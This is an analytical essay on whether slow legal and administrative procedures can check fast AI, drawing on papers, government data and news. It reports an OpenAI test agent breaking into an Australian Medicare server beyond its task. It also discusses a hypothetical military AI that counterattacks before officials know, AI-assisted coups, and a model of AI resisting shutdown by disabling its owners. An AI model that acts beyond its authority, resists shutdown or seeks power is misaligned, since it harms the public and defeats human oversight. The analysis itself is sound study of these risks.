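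The copyright cases also count against Dickinson's faith in courts. Companies defend training as "fair use", a broad standard that judges developed before Congress wrote it into the copyright statute in 1976. This is the kind of flexible law he recommends. Congress did not have to amend it to cover AI, but more than three years after ChatGPT came out, the courts had not settled what it requires. Courts were also slow in one of his own examples, the main federal anti-hacking statute. Congress passed it in the 1980s, appeals courts disagreed for decades about a key phrase, and the Supreme Court settled the question only in 2021.

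Slow courts can work against those using AI. Health-care companies, for example, may avoid AI tools while it is unclear who is liable for mistakes. Courts can also act quickly, as they did when Anthropic won a preliminary injunction after the Department of Defense labelled it a supply chain risk. Wilf-Townsend thinks that without the injunction, a case moving at the usual pace would have done the company lasting damage. He concludes that nobody can predict who will benefit from delay.

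### Actions that finish before anyone can review them

Judges in the copyright cases have had years to act, but Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, imagines a case in which they would have minutes. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes a hypothetical cyberattack and the response of an AI system at US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force.

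| Time | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 3:47 a.m. | A foreign military's AI probes the control systems of the eastern US power grid |
| 30 milliseconds later | Cyber Command's AI detects the probe and puts the chance that it is preparation for an attack at 99.7% |
| Less than a second after that | The AI rejects milder responses and chooses a counterattack, using authority that officials delegated in advance |
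| 3:50 a.m. | The counterattack has taken foreign air defences offline and disrupted military communications and power grids |
| 3:51 a.m. | A Cyber Command officer learns of the completed operation |
| 7:30 a.m. | The president hears about it at breakfast |
| Later that day | Congressional leaders learn of it when CNN breaks the story |

The system in this story uses standing authority, and it does not break into anything or disobey anyone. Congress has the power to declare war and to refuse money for one, but neither power helps if members learn of an act of war from television. Secrecy adds to the delay. Rozenshtein borrows the phrase "double black box" from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks for an AI system that even its designers can't fully explain, inside a military programme that outsiders are not allowed to see. Members of Congress would have to gain access to the programme and understand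 the system before they could decide whether to object.

The scenario describes a single dangerous decision, which isn't yet capture. Rozenshtein thinks it could lead to capture, because each completed operation becomes a precedent for the next and Congress's role shrinks without anyone voting to reduce it. Someone had to write the protocols that let the AI counterattack, which presumably took weeks or months, and Congress could have objected then if it had known about them. The speed of the attack matters so much in the scenario because the decision to allow a counterattack was made earlier, slowly and out of public view.

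Similar problems could arise inside the country, where people would normally go to court. Rozenshtein also co-wrote Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda on the federal government's use of advanced AI. It raises the concern that AI systems can make decisions and carry them out at the same time, at a speed and scale that leave courts no chance to issue an injunction.

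Suppose an agency's AI unlawfully cancels a hundred thousand people's benefits overnight. A judge might hold an emergency hearing the next day and order the agency to restart the payments, but the order would not restore a home that someone lost because their rent payment bounced. If the agency had used human caseworkers, the cancellations might have taken months, and the first few hundred people affected could have gone to court in time to protect the rest.

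People who come to court after the harm is done have to rely on remedies such as compensation, which Lawfare warns are harder to get, especially from the federal government, and may not be enough. People can generally sue the government for money only where Congress has allowed it, so Lawfare asks whether Congress should let them do so when the government's use of AI violates their rights. It also notes that victims may struggle to work out whom to sue, because an AI system acting online need not reveal that it works for the government. Preliminary injunctions against government policies have also become harder to get, even without AI.

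### When only the defender has to wait

Delay does the most damage when only one side faces it. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collects arguments about whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. One is that defenders have more bureaucracy. A government office may need approval to buy a security tool, hire an expert or wipe an infected computer. A criminal who wants to use a new AI tool on the office's network needs no such approval, so faster technology helps the attacker more when approvals slow the defender.

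Suppose an attacker needs ten days of technical work to break into a network. The defender needs two days of technical work to close the hole and eight days to get approval, so both take ten days. If AI then makes technical work ten times faster for both, the attacker needs one day, while the defender needs a little over eight because approval takes as long as before. Even AI that worked a hundred times faster than the original staff would save the defender less than five more hours.

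This reasoning applies to a legislature or agency only if the attacker, like a hacker, can act without its consent.

Lohn also gives reasons to doubt that attackers will always gain more. An organisation can approve future versions of a security tool in advance, or let staff make urgent decisions on their own. Attackers are already fast, so defenders may have more to gain from AI in some tasks, such as installing security updates across a large network. Attackers may also have to go slowly to avoid detection. He calls his assessments preliminary and does not say which side will gain more overall.

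He expects larger strategic decisions to stay slow for as long as people want to control them. But he thinks organisations may hand these decisions to AI anyway, because they fear their rivals will do it first. An institution that did this would respond faster, but it would also give AI the kind of standing authority that Cyber Command's system has in Rozenshtein's story.

### Speeding up a lawful takeover

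Defenders of slow procedures reasonably argue that someone who takes ten years to capture an institution gives voters and courts many chances to object, but AI might shorten that time. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is mostly about leaders who use automated armies, but it also considers leaders who work within the political system to remove the checks on their power.

The argument depends on a few people having exclusive access to AI that is far more capable than anyone else's. Forethought, a research organisation, gives several reasons why this might happen. Training costs are rising, so fewer companies can afford to compete. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and those months would matter much more if AI were speeding up its own development. A chief executive or head of state could also demand unrestricted use of the best system on grounds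 of productivity or national security.

If everyone had equally good AI, a leader's opponents could use it to spot a legal trick and prepare an answer. A leader with exclusive access would have AI systems working as extra strategists and lawyers, and opponents would not. These systems could look for loopholes in constitutional safeguards, plan alliances and write messages that win large majorities. They could also find legal powers that the government has never had enough staff to use fully, which the leader could then use against political opponents. Each step might be lawful, or at least have an innocent explanation.

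Slow procedures delay each change, but many changes can go through them at once, so an AI that speeds up preparation can greatly shorten a large programme. Suppose a president wants twenty changes to agency rules that would together weaken every body able to investigate the White House. Each takes a year to go through notice and comment, and the president's lawyers can prepare only two a year, so the whole programme takes more than ten years. If an AI prepares all twenty in a month, they can go through notice and comment at the same time and take effect about thirteen months after the president starts.

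Exclusive access mainly removes the delays on the leader's own side, which in the example account for about nine of the ten years. Twenty proposals at once would still attract more attention than two a year, and a court could suspend some of them. AI also can't bring forward a congressional election, and the leader may lose it if persuasion fails.

Forethought similarly observes that building a serious military force today takes many people a long time, so others would notice a private army and shut it down long before it could challenge a national military. This delay protects institutions much as slow procedures are meant to, but it comes from the work itself rather than from a committee or court. If AI designed the weapons and robots built them, a small group might build such a force in secret within months, even with every law against private armies still in force. Some of the protection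 against lawful capture may also come from slow work, since rewriting a government's rules has so far needed many lawyers and officials.

### How much of this has happened

An obvious objection is that the most alarming parts of this case, Rozenshtein's 3:47 a.m. counterattack and Forethought's coups, are invented scenarios. A scenario can show that an outcome is possible and which safeguards would fail, but not how likely the outcome is. It also leaves out whatever its writer did not think of, such as a cautious general who refuses to delegate the decision.

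The writers differ on how far off these dangers are. Rozenshtein says everything he describes could be done with existing tools or those of the next few years. Lawfare says many of the risks it describes could arise with systems that already exist or are under development, but it concedes that AI has not yet fundamentally changed how the executive branch works. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that the risks it described depended on AI far more advanced than the systems of that time. METR's measurements suggest that the gap has since narrowed considerably for software work, though not necessarily for the political strategy that a lawful takeover needs.

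Some of what the case describes has already happened. Rules lag behind AI, as the European and American examples show, and the copyright lawsuits have run for years while the companies they concern have grown enormously. Governments also let machines act without a person approving each action. Rozenshtein reports that the federal cybersecurity agency's automated systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. Blocking a connection is much less serious than launching a counterattack, since a wrongly blocked connection is usually easy to restore. He also reports that the Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. Such software could probably also look for signs of disloyalty, but he presents that as a possibility.

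The dismantling of the foreign-aid agency USAID in 2025 is the clearest recent case of a government acting faster than the courts could respond. It supports the claim that slow review can fail, but it did not depend on advanced AI, which suggests that determined officials can outrun review at human speed. Like the AI companies that trained their models without asking a court, these officials acted first and left their opponents to go through a slow procedure.

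## Does a fast AI have to wait for the procedure?

Slow procedures expose an institution when they delay its defenders rather than whoever is seeking power over it. If the officials who dismantled USAID had needed Congress's consent first, the delay would have protected the agency instead of holding up its defenders.

Prior approval and later review also differ in what happens when the authority does nothing. A regulator who is overworked or has not understood a request blocks it by default under prior approval, but lets the action through under later review. The difference grows when one side is fast. If an AI sends an agency ten thousand requests in a day and the staff can read fifty, the other 9,950 wait under prior approval. If the AI instead takes ten thousand actions that the staff can only challenge afterwards, 9,950 of them take effect unread.

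US merger law mixes the two. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days before completing it. They don't need the government's consent, and officials who want to block a merger generally have to go to court. But the wait gives officials time to review the deal before the companies combine their staff and factories, which is hard to undo.

### How long each side needs

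A simple model, with invented numbers, shows when a delay matters. An action becomes a fait accompli if

*consent + work < noticing + deciding + enforcing*

The left side is the wait for any consent plus the time it takes to carry out the action until it is hard to undo. The right side is the response time. Both are counted from the day someone first asks for the power.

Suppose a software vendor wants a benefits agency to replace the caseworkers who handle its claims with the vendor's AI. Installing the system and dismissing the staff takes 60 days. If the vendor needs a new statute, Congress takes 400 days to pass it, so the whole plan takes 460 days. If an official can approve the plan under standing authority, approval takes 10 days and the whole plan takes 70. Opponents need 20 days to notice the plan, 60 to get a court decision and 10 to enforce it, for a total of 90 days.

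| Where the extra delay falls | New statute | Standing authority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 460 days against 90: opponents are in time | 70 days against 90: opponents are too late |
| 30 days on the grant | 490 against 90: in time | 100 against 90: in time |
| 30 days on the response | 460 against 120: in time | 70 against 120: too late |
| 30 days on both | 490 against 120: in time | 100 against 120: too late |

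The opponents of the statute have 370 days to spare, so an extra month makes no difference to them. But they are 20 days late against the official. Adding 30 days to the grant puts them 10 days ahead, but adding 30 days to the response as well puts them 20 days behind again, so slowing everyone down equally does not change the result. The table also shows that a slow court can undo a safeguard. Even after the longer wait for consent stretches the official's plan to 100 days, a 30-day court backlog lets the vendor finish first.

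The effect of a delay depends on which grant it slows. If Congress added a stage to its own procedure, the statute would take longer, but the official would still need only 70 days. Legislators who responded to fast AI by slowing lawmaking would add protection to the route that already has the most.

Faster AI shortens the work but not the wait for consent. If the vendor's AI cut the work from 60 days to six, the official's route would take 16 days, and an extra 30 days on the grant would bring it only to 46. But a 90-day waiting period would be long enough however fast the AI was, because the opponents could finish their response before the vendor started work. So a waiting period has to last as long as the people it is meant to help need to respond, and it has to begin with a public notice so that they know to start.

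In practice nobody knows the response time in advance. If every length from 60 to 120 days were equally likely, the official's 70-day plan would succeed about 83% of the time. Adding 30 days to the grant would lower that to about 33%. The model also assumes that opponents notice the plan after 20 days. That is probably too long for a bill, since Congress publishes bills, and may be too short for a decision inside an agency.

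### Routes that need no new consent

US federal agencies mostly approve their own uses of AI, under rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). This memo is from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. OMB told agencies to cut "bureaucratic bottlenecks" and to let trained officials accept risks "at the lowest appropriate level".

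OMB is stricter about "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before starting one, an agency must test the system, write an impact assessment and have a colleague who did not work on the system review the assessment. This is a form of prior approval, but the agency is approving its own use. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement by giving written reasons, and must tell OMB within 30 days. Small, short pilots are exempt if that officer certifies them. OMB also says the memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by an untested system would have to sue under some other law.

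Officials can widen a power like this by reinterpreting it. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for federal employment decisions. In August 2026 the government's human resources agency, the Office of Personnel Management, advised that AI for evaluating job applicants usually isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The office reasoned that an official who independently reviews the evidence and the AI's logic provides a separate justification for the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, thought the guidance was generally a positive step, but he warned that an AI's summaries and recommendations can strongly affect who gets a job even though the hiring agency doesn't have to apply the safeguards.

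This exemption depends on the quality of the official's review, and some agencies lack the staff to do one. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT security at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" after cuts to staff and contractors. He was not talking about hiring. He would give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. A senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, who spoke at the same event, still wanted humans in the loop.

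Contracts are another way to adopt AI without waiting for a slow procedure. An agency can buy an AI system with money it already has, and two private companies can make a deal without telling any public body. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave this information. A contract can make an agency reliant on a system, which makes the system hard to remove. OMB recommends that agencies consider contract terms to prevent this, but does not require such terms.

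Software updates can change what a system does after an agency has approved it. A tool that only summarised claims in January might recommend decisions by June, without the agency buying anything new. For high-impact uses, OMB wants agencies to watch for such changes and reassess the system after significant ones. But its definition of an AI system leaves out common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, so some AI added to these products by an ordinary update may not be reviewed this way.

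Private owners need even less permission. The owner of a data centre or a payment network can make lawful changes to it overnight. A US company can generally release a new AI model without a regulator's approval, though some bills in Congress would change that. Owning a system gives no formal authority over the agencies that use it, but an agency that depends on the system may have to adapt to the owner's changes.

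### How much AI the US government already uses

OMB collects a yearly inventory of AI uses in the federal government. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) tells agencies to list uses that are in development, being piloted, in operation or retired, including those from outside suppliers. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

Federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). GovExec puts the previous year's total at 1,757, which would mean the number more than doubled, but ExecutiveGov puts it at about 2,133, which makes the increase 69%. Some of the increase came from better reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 mainly because it started including research and development, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70%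 in 2025, per OMB*.

About half of the 3,611 AI uses were in operation or on trial. The Washington Examiner op-ed *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) puts that figure at 1,818 and the number of high-impact uses at 445. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 215 of the high-impact uses and the Justice Department 114. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, just over half of its total, support public services and benefits processing, according to Brookings. The Administration for Children and Families, which funds social programmes, uses two AI tools to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with President Trump's orders against diversity programmes, FedScoop reports. Those tools do work that career officials might once have done slowly or reluctantly, and the agency could use them without Congress passing a law first.

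Even the agencies' own safeguards are hard to check from outside. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the information that OMB requires about safeguards. The agencies may have tested those systems without recording it. In April 2026 agencies had to make certain high-impact uses comply with the rules or stop them. According to FedScoop, several agencies edited their inventories around that time, and some removed the high-impact label from particular uses.

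These figures show how easily AI can enter government, but not how much control it has there. Many of the uses are minor, and agencies had retired roughly 9% of them, so officials can still switch systems off. Adoption is also slow in places. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known status were still being developed or tested, and blamed a shortage of technical staff, a cautious culture and a budget process that starts a year and a half before the money arrives. These obstacles delay AI, though none of them is a veto point.

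### Whether institutions limit how fast AI can take effect

The best-known argument that such obstacles will keep AI's effects gradual is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them, and adopting those products. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough does not transform a hospital or a ministry the next year. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. They also expect people and organisations to stay in control, and reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI would suddenly outpace everyone.

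Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI does good or harm when someone deploys it, and that people can intervene at many points between a model becoming more capable and its effects on society. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. An AI that became a hundred times better at law would still need a judge to rule. They write that these limits are external "and should be", so their claim is partly advice. If an agency lets an AI act without anyone's approval, it removes a limit that the argument relies on.

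In November 2026, after another year and a half of rapid progress, Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society. They call institutions an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and they want to ask how the trials could be made faster. They agree with defenders of delay that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they don't want to preserve a procedure just because it is slow.

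Federal experience partly supports them. An agency can give its staff AI long before AI changes how the agency works. An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, FedScoop reports. That is fast for a government. Yet a State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves staff about two hours a week on average, according to Will.

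The argument may not cover someone who ignores the rules, because its speed limits come from regulation, professional norms, habit and the time people take to change how they work. Someone who breaks into a hospital's computers needs neither a regulator's consent nor the hospital's decision to adopt anything. In the timing model, the wait for consent drops to zero, and the only delay before a fait accompli is the time the work itself takes. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so here they call for more resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, rather than relying on bottlenecks. They consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

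However, capturing an institution usually takes more than a break-in. Suppose an AI forges an order directing a benefits agency to change who qualifies. The forgery works until someone checks it, and lasting control would require staff to keep obeying and courts to keep treating the order as valid. Ignoring the rules is therefore better suited to destroying records or moving money than to running the agency for years. The attacker might still turn a quick crime into lasting influence, for example by stealing private messages and blackmailing the officials who wrote them.

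Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest when applied to an insider with standing authority. An agency head who puts an obedient AI in charge of claims breaks no rule and has already adopted the technology. The remaining obstacles are the ones Brookings found, such as staff shortages and slow budgets, and the White House is trying to remove several of them.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about policy, but says they are "deeply wrong" to see AI as merely a new tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. If the essay is right, slow adoption would give people time but would not guarantee that they could control the technology.

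### Whether an AI would choose the lawful route

An AI with goals of its own might ask openly for more freedom and avoid fraud and theft, because people might otherwise switch it off. Bales gives the same reason for an AI to avoid violence. This reason is strongest for an AI about as capable as a person, and weakens as the AI gets better at avoiding detection.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think that today's law pushes AI the other way. They consider AI systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work and whose goals differ somewhat from ours. The law treats such a system as its owner's property. The owner has good reason to switch it off or reprogram it, because a system that shares more of the owner's goals would be worth more. The AI then has good reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling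 the other first.

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein model it formally, and a made-up example can illustrate it. If humans and the AI both keep the peace, each gets 3 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking scores higher whatever the other side does, with 5 instead of 3 if the other side keeps the peace and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. So both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3.

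Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help much, because it already expects its owner to switch it off. A mutual promise not to destroy each other also fails as a contract, because after a breach the wronged side would no longer exist to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving such systems the basic legal rights companies have to make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them. Humans could then promise an AI computing power in return for a cancer cure, and a court could enforce the bargain. Each trade would leave both sides better off and give them a reason to keep trading.

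Suppose trade in the example adds 4 to each side's score as long as both keep the peace. Each side then scores 7 when both are peaceful, while a side that attacks a peaceful partner still scores 5. But attacking remains the better reply to an attack, so peace lasts only if each side expects the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that catastrophic conflict could still happen with these rights in place. The rights also do less to deter secret crimes, because an AI can profit from both trade and fraud if nobody discovers the fraud.

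Slow procedures could give institutions some protection from an AI that sought legal rights by lawful means. It would need a statute or a series of court rulings, and its opponents could see the campaign coming and resist it at every veto point. But a long wait might also give the AI a reason to try unlawful means. Companies replace their models often, and an AI that expected its owner to retrain it within six months would gain little from a right that Congress might grant in three years, unless it cared what happened to later models.

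People who think slow procedures expose institutions would worry about what an AI could do once Congress gave it the rights to own property and sign contracts. It could buy companies, hire lobbyists and become the main supplier of an agency's software, mostly without waiting for anyone's approval. The rights that make violence less attractive to the AI would also give it more ways to gain influence without new consent. Courts could enforce each contract, but that may not be enough if an agency can't pay benefits without the AI's software. Such an agency is in a poor position to sue the AI, much as the humans in Salib and Goldstein's argument could not sue over a broken promise of peace.

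An AI can already get some of this through a person or company that lets it use their legal standing. In many private deals, the signature of that person or company is the only consent needed on the AI's side.

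## Would institutions notice in time, or be swamped?

Slow procedures can make the capture of an institution visible, but only if the captor goes through them. A break-in leaves no documents for the public to read. Where public documents exist, someone still has to read them, and AI has made it easy to write more than anyone can read.

### A break-in that Australia heard about twelve weeks later

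In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's national health insurance. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and had asked it to find out how much the government spent on medicine, according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026).

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a different health agency. It then found a way to make the Medicare server carry out instructions sent through its public interface, without an account or password. The agent read some internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server.

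| Date in Australia, 2026 | What happened | Days since the break-in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the Medicare site | 0 |
| 12 August | By now, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the vulnerability is real | 88 |
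| 19 September | The prime minister's office and senior cyber security officials know | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI took eight weeks to notice the incident because it was not looking for it. It found the incident while reviewing billions of past test and training runs, a review it began after its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. It then waited another four weeks to tell the agency because it wanted to finish investigating and give a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

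The government added delays of its own. OpenAI had emailed a public address for reporting security problems. Staff check that inbox once a day, and it receives many hoaxes. After reading the email, they took four more days to confirm the problem. They told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September but did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny, which relays the Guardian's reporting.

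Still, 83 of the 97 days passed before the government received any message. A faster parliament or court would not have shortened that wait. In the earlier example of the benefits agency, a vendor with an official's approval needed 70 days to install its system and dismiss the caseworkers. A government that took 83 days to hear about this would have found out only after the caseworkers were gone.

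The break-in did little damage, and nobody lost control of an institution. The agent was looking for statistics, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patients' records or kept any access to the server. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Albanese called the incident completely unacceptable but said its direct effects were minor.

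It is hard to say whether an attempt at capture would take more or less time to notice than this incident did. It might take longer, because the company that owned this agent kept records of what it did and eventually reported itself, and someone using AI to take over an agency would presumably do neither. But it might also be noticed sooner, because copying a few files doesn't disrupt anyone's life, and if an attacker changed who gets a benefit, the people who lost it would soon complain.

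Australia's public procedures did work afterwards. Kwon apologised at the inquiry on 6 October, less than two weeks after the news broke. A minister released the emails and text messages on 23 November at a senator's request, so the public now knows about the government's delays as well as OpenAI's. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly", and OpenAI says it would support mandatory reporting. But a company can only report what it has noticed. If the law had required OpenAI to tell the government within a day of recording the incident, the government would have learned of it about four weeks sooner, but that would still have been nearly eight weeks after it happened.

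### Whether capable governments hide their failures

Officials can also lose sight of what happens inside their own agencies. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) describes how, without anyone breaking in, officials might keep their formal authority and go on signing decisions while control passes to whatever selects the documents they read and drafts the text they sign.

The name comes from imperial China. After a major rebellion in the eighth century, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and a traditional history records that their office grew more powerful than the chancellor's. The emperors had bypassed a slow procedure to save time, and as a result they lost their view of what was going on. An AI system that summarises case files for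 a busy official is in a similar position to the messengers. The official can reject the summary, but checking it against the files takes far longer than approving it.

Niu adds that an efficient administration may deal with its mistakes internally, so they never become public scandals. One example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded repayments from people on welfare. It treated the debts as correct and left poor people to prove otherwise, which few could do. Ministers therefore heard little about the harm until it was large enough to force a royal commission.

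To test the idea, Niu studied ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, checking whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports, recorded any AI failure in each country each year. The main predictor was the United Nations' Online Service Index, which measures how far a government has put its services online. Niu compared each country with itself over time and adjusted for national income, urbanisation, high-technology exports and the share of workers with AI skills. As governments became more capable and more digital, the database became less likely to record a failure.

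We would see this if capable governments hid their failures, but also if they had fewer failures. Niu says that a year without a recorded incident is not evidence of safety, but it is not evidence of concealment either. Journalists might also have lost interest in minor AI failures during the same years, or turned to those of large American companies. A researcher would need agencies' internal error logs to see whether mistakes had become rarer or were just made public less often.

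The sample is also small, with at most 90 observations from ten countries over nine years. The UN publishes its index only every second year, so about half of the annual figures can't be new measurements. Niu calls the study a plausibility probe, which seems right. It gives some reason to worry that public scandals are a poor guide to how well governments control their AI, but it can't show that control has shifted.

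### Comments and requests that cost nothing to write

Institutions could also receive more than they can read. American agencies have to answer serious objections to the rules they propose, and writing such an objection used to take a lawyer or an engineer several days. An AI can write a hundred in an afternoon, and some of them may be serious enough to require an answer.

A large number of comments on a proposed rule matters less by itself than the news coverage suggests. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that proposed rules rarely attract 100,000 comments, and that the law does not require agencies to consider how many they receive. Both used to read and answer comments for the federal government. They think a high total can show officials how the public feels but may bury the few comments that would improve the rule.

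The comment totals have also been unreliable. Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on regulations.gov, the government's website for comments, could enter the number of people it represented, up to 999,999. The site added that number to its count, so a person could inflate the total without using AI. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on a public-lands proposal, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Reporters had been citing 500,000 comments on a White House plan to change the rules for federal grants, when the true figure was just over 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the field about two months after the test became public.

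A campaign using AI to delay a rule would do better to submit a thousand different arguments than a million copies of one. If officials spent two minutes on each of 164,000 comments, they would need about 5,500 hours, or a year's work for two or three people. Software can save most of that time by grouping identical letters. But if just 1% of the comments each made a different technical point that took four hours to research and answer, those 1,640 comments would take about 6,600 hours, and grouping would not help.

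People were submitting fake comments by the million before today's AI existed. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million that one college student had submitted with simple software. Each side had millions of fakes, and the commission repealed the rule.

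In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, a regional air pollution agency in Southern California, voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones, after receiving more than 20,000 comments opposing them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the campaign against the rules had used CiviClick, a platform that advertises AI-powered advocacy. When the agency contacted a small sample of the people named as senders, a few said they had not written anything.

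The comments could have changed the result, since two board members voting the other way would have reversed it. But the rules would have raised costs for some homeowners, and business groups and local politicians were also fighting them. A handful of denials in a small sample isn't enough to establish how many of the 20,000 comments were sent in the names of people who knew nothing about them, and some may have come from real opponents who let the software choose the words. The case shows that such a campaign can coincide with a close defeat for a regulator, but not that AI caused the defeat.

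In both cases the flood came while an agency was deciding whether to change a rule. If agencies have to read and answer everything before they act, flooding them favours whoever wants to keep the current rules. That could protect people from an agency trying to give itself new powers over them, but it could also protect an AI company from a rule that would restrict what it is already allowed to do.

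Federal agencies have started to feel the strain in procurement, a less public part of their work. Before buying something, they often ask companies what is on the market. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies* that AI-generated answers have inundated them and that, according to a Transportation Department official, the whole government is organising a response. An agency can come to rely on AI without any new law by buying software, and staff sifting worthless answers have less time to consider whether they could ever leave the vendor they choose.

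### More lawsuits from people without lawyers

The best evidence that AI is changing the load on a public institution comes from the federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) studied about 2.8 million civil cases filed in fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs who represented themselves ("pro se") filed 11.3% of the cases before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and 16.9% afterwards. Their share was 22.3% in the last quarter of the data, which ended in September 2025.

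For fifteen years the share had risen by less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. After ChatGPT's release it rose by about three points a year. The rise was gradual, which fits a tool that people take up over time, and it remained after Cohen-Sasson adjusted for the pandemic, the court district and the type of case. It was largest in civil rights cases and in a mixed category of claims under other federal statutes, but the share fell in Social Security and immigration cases.

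To see whether AI was writing the complaints, Cohen-Sasson examined the text of 12,842 of them from those two growing categories. The test combined three features that other researchers have linked to AI-written prose:

- sentences of more uniform length
- more of the words that language models overuse
- a more varied vocabulary

The study ranked every complaint on each feature and flagged those that ranked, on average, above roughly three quarters of the others. Some people wrote like this before ChatGPT existed, so the relevant measure is the growth in the flagged share. That share grew by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on the courts' standard forms, which leave less room for AI prose.

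The flag does not prove that any particular person used AI. But the flagged share rose almost in step with the number of ChatGPT users, and the share of complaints with all three features rose from 2.1% to 8.3%. The test will also have missed people who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint themselves.

Among the freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, the flagged ones looked more professional but did worse. The outcomes cover only cases that had ended.

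| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff not seen before in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Ended before the defendant had answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed by the court | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, where a judgment named a winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The difference in dismissals is probably not due to chance, but the difference in wins could easily be, since the 6.4% is three wins in 47 cases. Many recent cases were still open, and cases that end early are often weak, so the dismissal rates may fall as the rest finish. Cohen-Sasson suggests that AI adds citations more readily than the specific facts a judge looks for, that easier drafting brings in weaker cases, and that chatbots may encourage people by agreeing with them. The study can't separate these explanations.

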